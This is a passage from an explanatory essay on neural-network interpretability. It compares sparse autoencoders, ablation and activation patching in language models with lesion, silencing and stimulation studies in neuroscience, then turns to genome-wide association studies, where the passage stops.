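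| Features present | Activations | Readings: dog, bridge, music | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bridge | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Dog and bridge | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is present. With two, both readings fall by half, and with three the directions cancel, so the layer represents a dog on a bridge with music the same way as an empty scene. How well the scheme works overall depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present independently on one input in a hundred, only about 1 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. That figure rises to 57 per cent if each is present half the time, and it would then be better to drop one feature and keep the other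 two at right angles.

Both neurons in the example are polysemantic, since "bridge" and "music" affect both. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks trained on artificial data, found polysemantic neurons alongside neurons with one clear meaning in the same layer. Real networks also contain both kinds. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth, and neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. According to the study, superposition itself should carry over to large networks, but it is much less certain that the geometrical results will, including tidy arrangements like the triangle above.

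How much a layer can store also depends on how later layers read it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mathematics. If a decoder can only take weighted sums, the layer's width must grow almost with the square of the number of features present at once, so twice as many features require nearly four times the width. If the decoder instead searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations, the width can grow roughly in proportion to the number of features. A researcher with a powerful decoder may therefore recover a feature that the network's own next layer cannot, because that layer has to take a weighted sum first.

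Polysemantic neurons are also weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. Take two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles. If both features are present, the activations are (0.2, 1.4), and the readings are

(0.2 × 0.8) + (1.4 × 0.6) = 1 and (0.2 × −0.6) + (1.4 × 0.8) = 1

with no interference at all. The layer has as many neurons as features and has merely arranged them at an angle to the neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same warning and adds that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. A sparse autoencoder that works well on a layer is therefore not proof that the layer was overcrowded.

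### Sparse coding

The sparse autoencoder comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to short bars and edges at particular angles. They cut photographs of natural scenes into small patches and had a computer learn a dictionary of patterns that could rebuild each patch by adding up only a few of them. The computer was given no information about brains, but it learned patterns of short bars and edges at different positions and angles, much like those that excite cells in the visual cortex.

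The method looks for a dictionary and a set of values that make the following total small:

(error in rebuilding the patch)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the values used)

The number λ sets the penalty for using the dictionary's patterns. If λ is high, the method uses few patterns and produces a rougher copy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains that a sparse autoencoder works the same way, but on a network's activations instead of images. It adds that no method that learns only by rebuilding the data, including these two, can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data without further assumptions. For example, an autoencoder trained on texts that never mention the Golden Gate Bridge without San Francisco could not reliably separate the two.

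Olshausen and Field could compare the computer's dictionary with electrode recordings that neuroscientists had already made of the cells' responses. Interpretability researchers usually lack such independent evidence, and for a language model the dictionary is often the only evidence that a given feature exists.

### Unique, complete and indivisible

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe an ideal list of features as unique, complete and atomic. A feature is atomic if it doesn't break down into simpler ones. They call units with all three properties canonical.

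To test completeness, they trained autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 and moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some entries only duplicated existing ones, but others improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions, so its dictionary must have been incomplete. For example, an entry for the phrase "make sure" appeared in a dictionary of 1,536 entries but had no counterpart in one of 768. On texts where this entry was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.589, twice as much as the larger one's.

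Very large dictionaries are incomplete too. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. A big enough dictionary could remove the error by giving every piece of text its own entry, but nobody would learn anything from it.

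Large dictionaries also tend to merge features. Suppose a network represents "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a blue square is (1, 1). A dictionary with an entry for each property must use both entries at a value of 1, for a total of 2. If it also has a "blue square" entry with direction (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the same activations from that entry alone, at a value of 1.41. Training penalises the total of these values, so it favours the merged entry even if the network handles colour and shape separately. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might learn the six basic properties, and a larger one the nine combinations.

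Leask and colleagues looked for such merging by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of the first. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into pieces representing science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. Given descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the original entry from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. But the second autoencoder accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation among the entries, so the pieces do not fully reconstruct them.

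The Einstein result by itself is only weak evidence that dictionary entries are arbitrary units, since cells also have parts, such as a nucleus, and biologists don't consider cells arbitrary. A more serious problem is that a larger dictionary may divide the whole layer differently, whereas a better microscope shows a nucleus inside the same cell. The division also depends on the training text. According to Sharkey and colleagues, autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations have one.

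### The same data, different features

The most direct test of uniqueness is to run the same tool twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random numbers each one started from. They counted two entries as shared if their directions were within about 45 degrees of each other, a generous standard that they applied both to the directions that detect a feature and to those that rebuild it.

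For Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 entries. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 entries, the share was 30 per cent. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's entries still appeared in no other run. Many of these entries made sense to a reader, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A researcher who did only one run and found that entry would have no reason to suspect that another run would miss it.

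Since interpretable entries can come and go, interpretability must be a poor test of whether a feature is real. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, had another language model describe each entry from the texts that activated it, and checked whether the descriptions identified the right words in new texts. The scores were often close to those for trained models, especially in the larger models. They fell to about the level of chance only when the researchers replaced every word with fresh random numbers each time it appeared.

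However, the untrained models contained different kinds of features. Their entries mostly responded to one word or a few, even in later layers. In trained models, the entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. As with the probes on BERT, some structure in the input survives random layers, so a high score shows that the description fits the entry, but not that training put the feature there.

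Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each entry in one dictionary had a similar counterpart in the others. About 52 per cent of entries recurred in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in 5 per cent or fewer. Removing recurring entries damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation and fragments of words.

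As a group, the unstable entries lay in much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. For example, the point (3, 1) in a plane is three steps along (1, 0) plus one step along (0, 1), but it is also two steps along (1, 1) plus one step along (1, −1). Two autoencoders could use different pairs of directions like these to describe every point in the plane equally well. Their individual entries would differ, even though both pairs span the same plane.

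To test whether this could explain their results, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which they confined to a plane. Their autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but entries for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the shared region is much larger than a plane, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance. But a classifier trained to recognise unstable entries from their directions in one run worked about as well in another, which chance would not explain. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

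On this evidence, a network is a little like an organ whose outline anatomists agree on, though they disagree about how to divide parts of it. If *Structuring Sparsity* is right that the curve detectors of InceptionV1 are fragments of one circle of angles, they may be an example, because a circle can be divided into any number of pieces, starting at any point.

There are also good arguments that networks do have natural parts. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that the values an autoencoder assigns are nearly unique if its dictionary meets a condition, roughly that the entries in any small group are close to perpendicular to one another. Twenty features in a plane could never meet this condition, but features spread over more dimensions might. When Gerasimov's group trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2, the share of recurring entries fell sharply, even though the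 descriptions still scored well for interpretability. Recurrence therefore reflects something that interpretability scores do not.

Recurrence is still a limited test, because all 96 runs used the same kind of tool. The microscopists who saw globules in animal tissue in the 1820s also agreed with one another. The share of recurring entries rose from 52 to about 81 per cent with an older type of autoencoder, but its reconstructions were less accurate. If features were like cells, the proportion of real ones should not depend so much on the tool.

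### Axes that matter in brains

Many single nerve cells have recognisable roles, which gives neuroscientists an advantage that is easy to miss when comparing brains with artificial networks. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that these roles arise partly because a nerve cell cannot fire at a rate below zero and every pulse uses energy.

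They consider two nerve cells that have to represent two independent quantities, such as an animal's speed and the brightness of the light, each varying between −1 and 1. If each cell represents one quantity, it needs a baseline rate of 1 to keep its firing from going below zero, and the two cells together fire at an average rate of 2. If each cell instead represents an equal mixture of the two, at 45 degrees to the original quantities, the mixtures range from −1.41 to 1.41. Each cell then needs a baseline of 1.41, and the average total rises to 2.83, which is 41 per cent more firing for the same information. Evolution and learning should therefore favour cells that each represent one quantity.

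The saving depends on the quantities varying independently, so that every combination of extremes occurs. On a graph of one against the other, the possible combinations fill a square, and rotating the square makes its corners reach further along the axes. If the combinations filled a circle, rotating it would change nothing, and neither arrangement would save anything over the other.

A transformer's residual stream has no such preference. Its numbers can be negative, and large ones use no more electricity than small ones. Later layers read it through weighted sums, so an engineer can rotate the whole stream and rotate the weights to match. Suppose the stream holds (1, 2) and a neuron reads it with weights (3, 1). The sum is 3 + 2 = 5. Turn both through the same angle of about 37 degrees and they become (−0.4, 2.2) and (1.8, 2.6):

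(−0.4 × 1.8) + (2.2 × 2.6) = −0.72 + 5.72 = 5

If the engineer also rotates everything that the layers write into the stream, the model gives the same output for every text. In some models, she first has to adjust a step that rescales the activations. Each number in the stream now represents something different, so the individual numbers may have no inherent meaning. The usual training algorithms can slightly favour some axes because they adjust each number separately, but the model's behaviour does not depend on those axes.

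Neurons in MLP layers are different. A threshold applies to each one separately, so rotating their activations would change what the network does. This may be partly why researchers found curve detectors in single neurons of InceptionV1. But a threshold is evidently not enough to give each neuron a single meaning, since MLP neurons in language models are often polysemantic. Energy use may also matter. Developers often penalise large weights during training, but usually by adding up their squares, and Whittington and Dorrell note that this penalty doesn't favour any axes. For example, rotating the weights (1, 2) to (−0.4, 2.2) leaves the sum of their squares at 5.

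Studying single cells may reveal differences that are lost in a summary of the whole population. Place cells fire when a rat is in one spot, and grid cells fire at many spots that form a regular triangular pattern. Summaries of the two populations' overall activity can look much the same. By looking at individual cells, neuroscientists realised that place cells probably serve memory for places, and grid cells general knowledge of space.

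Whittington and Dorrell admit that their case is "a long way from substantiated". It is strongest for the brain's systems for navigation and planning, and weaker for vision, where nobody knows the algorithm. It also fits poorly with Rigotti's prefrontal cells, which each respond to both the task and the picture. Perhaps the monkeys' task required combinations that cells responding to only one or the other could not supply, in which case the benefit of mixing outweighed its drawbacks.

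This difference may weaken an optimistic argument about artificial networks. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found that a rat would work to receive an electric current in certain parts of its brain. They had crude electrodes and almost no theory, and the brain had not evolved to be easy to study. Some people conclude that capable systems can be quite easy to understand, and that interpretability researchers should expect to do at least as well. But the brain's limits on energy and wiring may have made it easier to study than a network without those limits. A brain region that drives an animal to seek rewards also corresponds only roughly to what people mean by reward, and a rough match may not be enough to establish whether a powerful AI system is safe.

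A more cautious conclusion is that developers could build similar limits into networks on purpose. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to directly encourage interpretable activations have produced models that perform worse than ordinary ones and still have some superposition.

### Cells reproduce and features do not

One objection to comparing features with cells is that features don't reproduce. Cells matter largely because they make more cells. A few cells of mould can have a large effect on a loaf of bread because they turn the bread into more mould, but no feature turns the activations around it into copies of itself. Most small structures can't reproduce, so finding small structures in a network isn't enough to justify the comparison, even if every autoencoder finds the same ones.

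But a natural part does not have to reproduce itself. Most nerve cells in an adult never divide, and neuroscientists have no doubt that they are separate units. Schwann was right that tissues consist of cells, even though he was wrong about where cells come from. Still, all living things consist of cells because each cell descends from an earlier one. Features have no such ancestry, so the objection does weaken the expectation, encouraged by the analogy, that every layer or even every network has the same kind of unit.

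Defenders of features often prefer to compare them with genes, which were useful long before anyone knew what they were. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word in 1909, deliberately leaving open what a gene was made of. Four years later the American geneticist Alfred Sturtevant published the first map of genes on a chromosome. He used the fact that paired chromosomes exchange segments before they pass into eggs or sperm, and that an exchange separates distant genes more often than close ones. If gene B lies between genes A and C, and A and B separate in 5 per cent of offspring and B and C in 3 per cent, then A and C should separate in about 8 per cent, which geneticists could check by breeding more flies.

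As late as 1934, Thomas Hunt Morgan, who ran the laboratory where Sturtevant made his map, said in his Nobel lecture that geneticists did not agree on whether genes were real or fictitious. Biologists later learned that genes consist of DNA, that many come in separated pieces and that some overlap. They still argue about how to define a gene. Sharkey and colleagues similarly think that a confused concept can be useful and that interpretability can make progress before anyone has a satisfactory definition of a feature.

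The gene is a good precedent for working with a vague concept, but not with unstable measurements. Geneticists disagreed about what genes were, yet different crosses put the same genes in the same order. In the 1930s Theophilus Painter, an American zoologist, examined the giant chromosomes in fruit flies' salivary glands under a microscope and found the genes in the order that breeding experiments had predicted. The recurring half of the dictionary that Gerasimov's group studied is perhaps comparable to Sturtevant's map. Interpretability researchers still need a check like Painter's, a method that finds the same features without assuming sparsity.

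## Does disabling or stimulating a part show what it does?

Researchers test whether a feature affects a network's behaviour by suppressing or amplifying it and seeing what changes. They need this test because a feature could appear in every sparse autoencoder and still have no effect. Neuroscientists have disabled and stimulated parts of the brain since the nineteenth century, and they have learned that the results can overstate what a part does or fail to reveal it.

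### Lesions, stimulation and the double dissociation

In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had understood speech but could say little except "tan". He found damage in the left frontal lobe and concluded that people need this region to speak. Nine years later the German physicians Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig passed electric currents into the cortex of dogs and made their legs move. A lesion shows whether a behaviour depends on a part, and stimulation shows whether the part can trigger it. Neither shows what the part contributes, which is why Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance from causal role.

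A single patient also cannot show that the damaged region is specific to speech. Suppose that speaking takes 80 units of some general mental resource and understanding takes 40. Damage that cuts the supply from 100 units to 60 would stop speech and spare understanding, even if the brain had no region for speech. But no cut could stop understanding and spare speech. In 1874 the German physician Carl Wernicke described patients with roughly this reverse pattern. They talked fluently but made little sense and understood poorly, and their damage lay further back in the brain. Together, Broca's and Wernicke's patients show a double dissociation, as did the two branches of the Dallas graph.

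Even a double dissociation can mislead. In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut damaged an artificial network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Some kinds of damage mostly affected concrete words and others mostly affected abstract ones, even though the network had no separate parts for the two. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that two tasks depend on a network in different ways, but weaker evidence that each task has its own part.

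Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare three forms of ablation. A researcher can replace a part's output with zero, with the part's average output, or with the part's output on an unrelated text. The third form, resample ablation, is a kind of activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of the network into another.

Patching tells a researcher more if she chooses the two texts carefully. Take the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which a model should complete with "baseball", and the same prompt with the name of a basketball player. Suppose she subtracts the model's score for "basketball" from its score for "baseball" and gets 6 on the first prompt and −4 on the second. She then copies one layer's activations from the first run into the second, and the difference rises from −4 to 1. The share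 of the gap that this one layer closes is

(1 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 0.5

so what she copied is enough to move the model halfway from one answer to the other. Hu and colleagues warn that such results can change with the way a researcher alters the prompt and scores the answer.

### Two small networks that mislead

In the first invented network, part A passes on its input, and part B supplies whatever A fails to deliver. The output is the sum of the two. With an input of 4:

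| Intervention | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Remove A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A produces all of the output in the intact network, but removing it leaves the output unchanged because B takes over. To see A's contribution, a researcher has to remove A while holding B at its usual value of 0. The output then falls by 4, which is A's direct effect. A's total effect, measured with B free to respond, is zero.

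The second network produces a song and a call, each made of three notes. For each note, it takes a signal, adds the output of a support part S and subtracts a threshold. If the result is below zero, it plays nothing. The signals are 3, 4 and 3, S always gives 2, and the threshold is 4 for the song and 1 for the call.

| | Song | Call |
|---|---|---|
| S intact | 1, 2, 1 | 4, 5, 4 |
| S removed | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 3, 2 |

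Removing S destroys the song and leaves the call quieter but otherwise the same. S outputs 2 on every note, so it cannot contain any of the tune. A researcher who saw only the effect of removing S might still name it the song centre, much as a transistor in a game computer can look like a Donkey Kong transistor. Two further experiments would show that S does not contain the tune. Replacing its output with its average, also 2, would change nothing, and lowering the song's threshold from 4 to 2 would bring the song back without S.

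### Birds that got their song back

Researchers at Harvard University accidentally found a case very like the second network. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Bence Ölveczky's group had trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern. When the researchers injected muscimol, a drug that briefly silences nerve cells, into the part of the motor cortex that moves the paw, the rats could no longer do the task. One injection damaged a rat's cortex, so Ölveczky decided to destroy the area permanently to see whether the effect was the same. Ten days later, without further practice, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

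Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, then looked for the cause in zebra finches, because biologists know the finch's song circuits well. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which probably sets the timing of the song. The researchers silenced Nif with muscimol in five birds. The birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs were as unstructured as a young bird's first attempts. The same dose just above Nif had no effect. The researchers destroyed Nif in five other birds. When these birds started singing again two days later, their songs were normal.

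To find out what happened in those two days, Otchy's group destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. HVC's resting activity collapsed immediately and recovered over the next few hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the birds sang as before. By the third day, HVC's activity during song had returned to its old pattern. In a simulation, removing Nif's input stopped signals partway along a chain of HVC cells, and the signals were restored when each cell could gradually lower its threshold. Other kinds of adjustment worked too, and the simulation doesn't prove that this one happens in finches.

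Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive if other areas need its activity but get no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that a behaviour depends on. Nif appears to be permissive for singing a song the bird already knows. It may still be instructive for something else, since young birds need it to learn to imitate a song.

An area that an animal can live without is not necessarily permissive, because the animal may have switched to another area after losing it. A lesion can't show whether this happened, because it can't be undone. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, used a reversible method in mice that had learned to detect faint patterns. They first used light to silence V1, the first visual area of the cortex, on a third of the trials, and the mice did much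 worse on those trials. Then they kept the light on throughout each session, and on the first full day the mice largely recovered. When they went back to silencing V1 on only a third of the trials, the mice failed again on those trials. The mice should have coped if another area had simply adjusted to the loss of V1's support.

Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally use V1 for this task but can use something else when V1 is unavailable for a whole session. The light reduced V1's activity by about three quarters, so the remaining activity may have helped, although mice with V1 destroyed also regained much of their ability within a week. Behaviour can also recover while changes in the brain persist. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes finches that lost their song for 30 to 90 days after researchers muted many of the inhibitory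 cells in HVC. The song came back, but some of the activity in HVC never returned to normal.

An artificial network's weights stay fixed in use, so the network can't readjust its thresholds to recover a behaviour after losing a part that supported it. To imitate a permanent lesion, a researcher would have to continue training the network without the part. Resample ablation is a quicker way to tell whether a part supports a behaviour or supplies information for it. It replaces the part's output with its output on another text, which keeps the output at a realistic level and removes only what it conveys about the current text. If a behaviour fails when the output is set to zero but survives resample ablation, the part was probably permissive. The test can misclassify a part that adjusts some general level to suit each text, because the behaviour would fail under both ablations and the part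 would look instructive.

### Backups in mice and in language models

Silencing a part can exaggerate its role, as in the finches, but it can also hide it, as a study of mice shows. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied mice that had to plan a movement and wait before making it. Activity in the premotor cortex during the wait predicts which movement will follow. When the researchers briefly silenced this area on one side of the brain, the activity soon returned, including the details that distinguish one planned movement from another. These details did not return when they silenced both sides. After cutting the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, they found that each side could keep up the activity alone. Either side can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other.

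Other animals have similar arrangements. In monkeys, two areas can each trigger quick eye movements. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, reports that permanently losing one area causes only a temporary deficit, while losing both causes a lasting one. Some backups may be silent until researchers disturb the brain. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment on the hippocampus, an area involved in memory for places. When researchers silenced the cells that had been active in the place where an animal received cocaine, a different, previously quiet set of cells became active. For this reason, *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* urges caution about any silencing experiment that leaves behaviour unchanged.

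Language models also compensate for missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. This ablation usually did less harm than the loss of the layer's direct effect on the model's output, though they had expected it to do at least as much, since later layers might also depend on the ablated layer. When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

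The restored 70 per cent has two sources: some later layers counteract the ablated layer less, and others contribute more. In an invented example, an attention layer adds 10 to the score of the right word, and a later MLP layer subtracts 4 in response. Ablating the attention layer should lower the score by 10. But the MLP layer no longer has anything to counteract, which restores 4, and another attention layer increases its contribution by 3, so the score falls by only 3. McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of change. After ablations in earlier layers, attention layers did more of the compensating, while at layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from MLP layers counteracting less.

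Rushing and Nanda repeated the test on single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the part of the expected drop in the right word's score that did not occur. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

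Some heads in the last layer showed self-repair too, although there was nothing after them that could take over. The explanation is a step called normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before the model chooses a word. If a head agrees with the rest of the stream, the stream shrinks when the head is gone, and everything left counts for more. Let r be the old size divided by the new one:

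change in score = (r − 1) × old score + r × change in the head's direct effect

If r = 1.02, the old score is 15 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the score changes by (0.02 × 15) − (1.02 × 0.5) = −0.21. The division alone offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of self-repair to this division. Setting a head's output to zero can shrink the stream so much that the right word's score rises, even though the head had been promoting that word.

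*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that self-repair is a special response to damage. The researchers compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in models that nobody had interfered with. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The average similarity between their contributions was about −0.2, on a scale where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. At that value, if the two contributions are equally large, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training went on. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer changed its correction to match.

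If a layer normally cancels part of the previous layer's output, it will cancel less when that layer is removed, and this will look like repair in an ablation experiment. This may account for some of the repair that McGrath's group measured. But GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this cancellation, and an earlier group first noticed backup heads in GPT-2, so cancellation cannot be the whole explanation.

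The mice are a closer match for self-repair than the finches that Hu and colleagues compare it to. Silencing Nif in the finches made it look more important than it was, while self-repair makes a part look less important than it is. The finches also recovered over days as their cells changed, whereas a language model compensates within a single run, with the same weights. The mice match only the cases in which another part takes over. Li's experiment has no equivalent of self-repair that comes from a layer that stops counteracting others, or from a division.

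### Selective parts and important parts

Researchers often choose to disable parts that respond to one clear thing. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues tested whether such parts matter most by removing neurons from networks that classify images. They found little relationship between how strongly a neuron favoured one class of image and how much accuracy fell without it. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2019) reviews the result.

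However, overall accuracy barely falls when the removed neuron matters for only one class. With 1,000 equally common classes, failing to recognise one of them lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A later analysis therefore measured the drop in accuracy for the class most affected by each removal. This drop correlated only weakly with the neuron's selectivity, at about 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a single class, but many were unimportant. The total size of a neuron's weights was among the better predictors of its importance.

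Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty as further evidence that a neuron's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance. They also cite experiments in which changing a recognisable neuron changed a network's behaviour. Self-repair complicates both kinds of result. A selective neuron with a good backup would look unimportant in any study that removes one neuron at a time, and Morcos's method could not distinguish it from a neuron that does nothing.

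### What a part can do and what it normally does

In the Scientific American article, Ölveczky says that techniques such as optogenetics may show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does. The Transmitter mentions two findings from artificial networks that raise the same problem.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stores facts. They scrambled the name in a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", restored the original activations in one place at a time, and noted which restorations brought back the right answer. This method, causal tracing, pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the model. They then changed the weights of such a layer so that the model placed the tower in Rome, which seemed to confirm the location. But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues edited facts in many layers and found that an edit's success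 had almost nothing to do with how strongly tracing pointed to the layer.

This is less strange than it sounds, because every layer of a transformer adds to the same running total. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the score for "Paris" and no layer adds anything for "Rome". An engineer who wants the model to answer "Rome" can change layer 5, or she can leave it alone and make layer 8 add 5 to the score for "Rome". The second edit shows that layer 8 can override a fact, but not where the model stores it. Hase's result therefore doesn't prove that tracing identified the wrong places, but it does mean that a successful edit is poor evidence for a location.

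Later in 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a subtler problem with patching a single direction instead of a whole layer. The problem fits into a network with three neurons. On an input x, the first and third neurons give x and the second always gives 0. The output is

(0 × first) + (2 × second) + (1 × third)

so the network simply copies its input by way of the third neuron. The first neuron carries x but has no effect, and the second would have an effect but never does anything.

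Now a researcher runs the network on 1, which gives activations of (1, 0, 1), and on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). She patches the direction that weighs the first two neurons equally, from the second run into the first. The difference between the runs along this direction is (2, 2, 0), so the activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is

(0 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 5

This is what she would expect if she had found where the network stores x. But she never changed the third neuron, which alone produces the output on ordinary inputs. The first neuron's activity determined the size of the patch's change, and the second, which is inactive on every ordinary input, passed that change on. Makelov's group found directions of this kind in real language models and argued that they could also explain why a fact can be edited in places where tracing does not locate it.

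Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed the criticized method, published a reply in January 2024. They showed that explanations both sides would accept can also count as illusions under Makelov's definition, and argued that the real cases resulted from how his group had trained and tested its directions. They still thought the examples had helped the field. The reply weakens Makelov's definition more than his warning, because in the three-neuron network the patch clearly opened a route that the network never uses, and the patched output alone would not reveal this.

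Steering can lead to the same mistake, because it often pushes activations far beyond their usual range. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that researchers need such extreme pushes because the next layer removes much of what they add. This suggestion depends on another of their findings, that the next layer cancels some directions almost completely and reinforces others, since the average cancellation of a fifth would hardly require extreme pushes. If the layer removes nine tenths of a push, a researcher has to add 50 to leave 5. The model may then do what the researcher wants, but in a state that no text would have produced.

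### What exact interventions add

McGrath and colleagues note that causal analysis of a network has nearly the opposite difficulties from causal analysis elsewhere, because researchers know every causal connection but not what most of the values mean. Researchers can also ablate exactly the parts of an artificial network they choose, whereas in a brain they can't be sure how much tissue they will disable. Otchy's group used electric current to destroy the brain area Nif in 11 birds, but removed enough of it in only four. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes the trade-off in deciding how much tissue to silence: too little may lead researchers to underestimate an area's role, and too much may disable its neighbours.

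Researchers can also reload a network's weights and try a hundred interventions on the same sentence, each starting from an identical state. By contrast, *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* warns that any manipulation moves a brain into a new state, so a second experiment on the same animal starts from slightly different conditions. The mice in Quintana's study had to pass through each stage in turn, over many days.

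She can also check an explanation at every step between the intervention and the output. Suppose part A in the first small network supplies the answer and B is a backup. Then B should give 0 in an ordinary run and rise to 4 when she removes A, leaving the output at 4. If she removes A and holds B at 0, the output should fall to 0. Any of these predictions could fail. An experimenter who saw only that the output stayed at 4 without A would have evidence suggesting that A does nothing. Otchy's group came close to such a test when it recorded from HVC, but it could not hold HVC at its normal activity while it silenced Nif.

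This largely addresses the warnings about support parts and about backups that become active only after damage. In a model with 1,000 attention heads, a researcher can remove one head and see which others change, instead of testing all 499,500 pairs. This method would miss a backup that is always active, because the backup's activity stays the same when the head is removed. Finding such backups still requires testing combinations.

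The warnings about what a part normally does are harder to answer, because the experiments that produced the illusions were already exact and repeatable. Makelov's group would have got the same misleading 5 with greater precision. To catch the mistake, a researcher needs to know how each part behaves on ordinary inputs without intervention. In the three-neuron network, it is enough to see that the second neuron is zero on all of them. In a language model, a direction that was inactive on a million sentences may be active on the next one, and the researcher cannot tell from the patch whether the model never uses that pathway or uses it only rarely.

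## Does a catalogue of parts allow prediction and repair?

Testing a network's parts one at a time is slow, so developers would like a catalogue where they could look up the part responsible for a behaviour and then monitor or change it. Geneticists have had something like this since the Human Genome Project ended in 2003. They knew the order of nearly all the letters in human DNA, but not what most of the sequence did, if anything. Their success since then at prediction and cure gives some idea of how useful a catalogue can be.

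### Searching the genome for causes

People's genomes differ at millions of places, called variants. At one variant, some people might have an A where others have a G. A genome-wide association study tests several hundred thousand to more than a million variants in thousands of people to see whether those with one version of a variant are taller, on average, or more often ill. With so many tests, geneticists need the same kind of correction for chance hits as the researchers who scanned the dead salmon.

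A hit identifies a region of DNA but not the cause within it, because people inherit nearby stretches of DNA together. *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases* (Manolio, Collins and colleagues, 2009) reported that more than 80 per cent of hits lay outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, which also made the hits hard to interpret.

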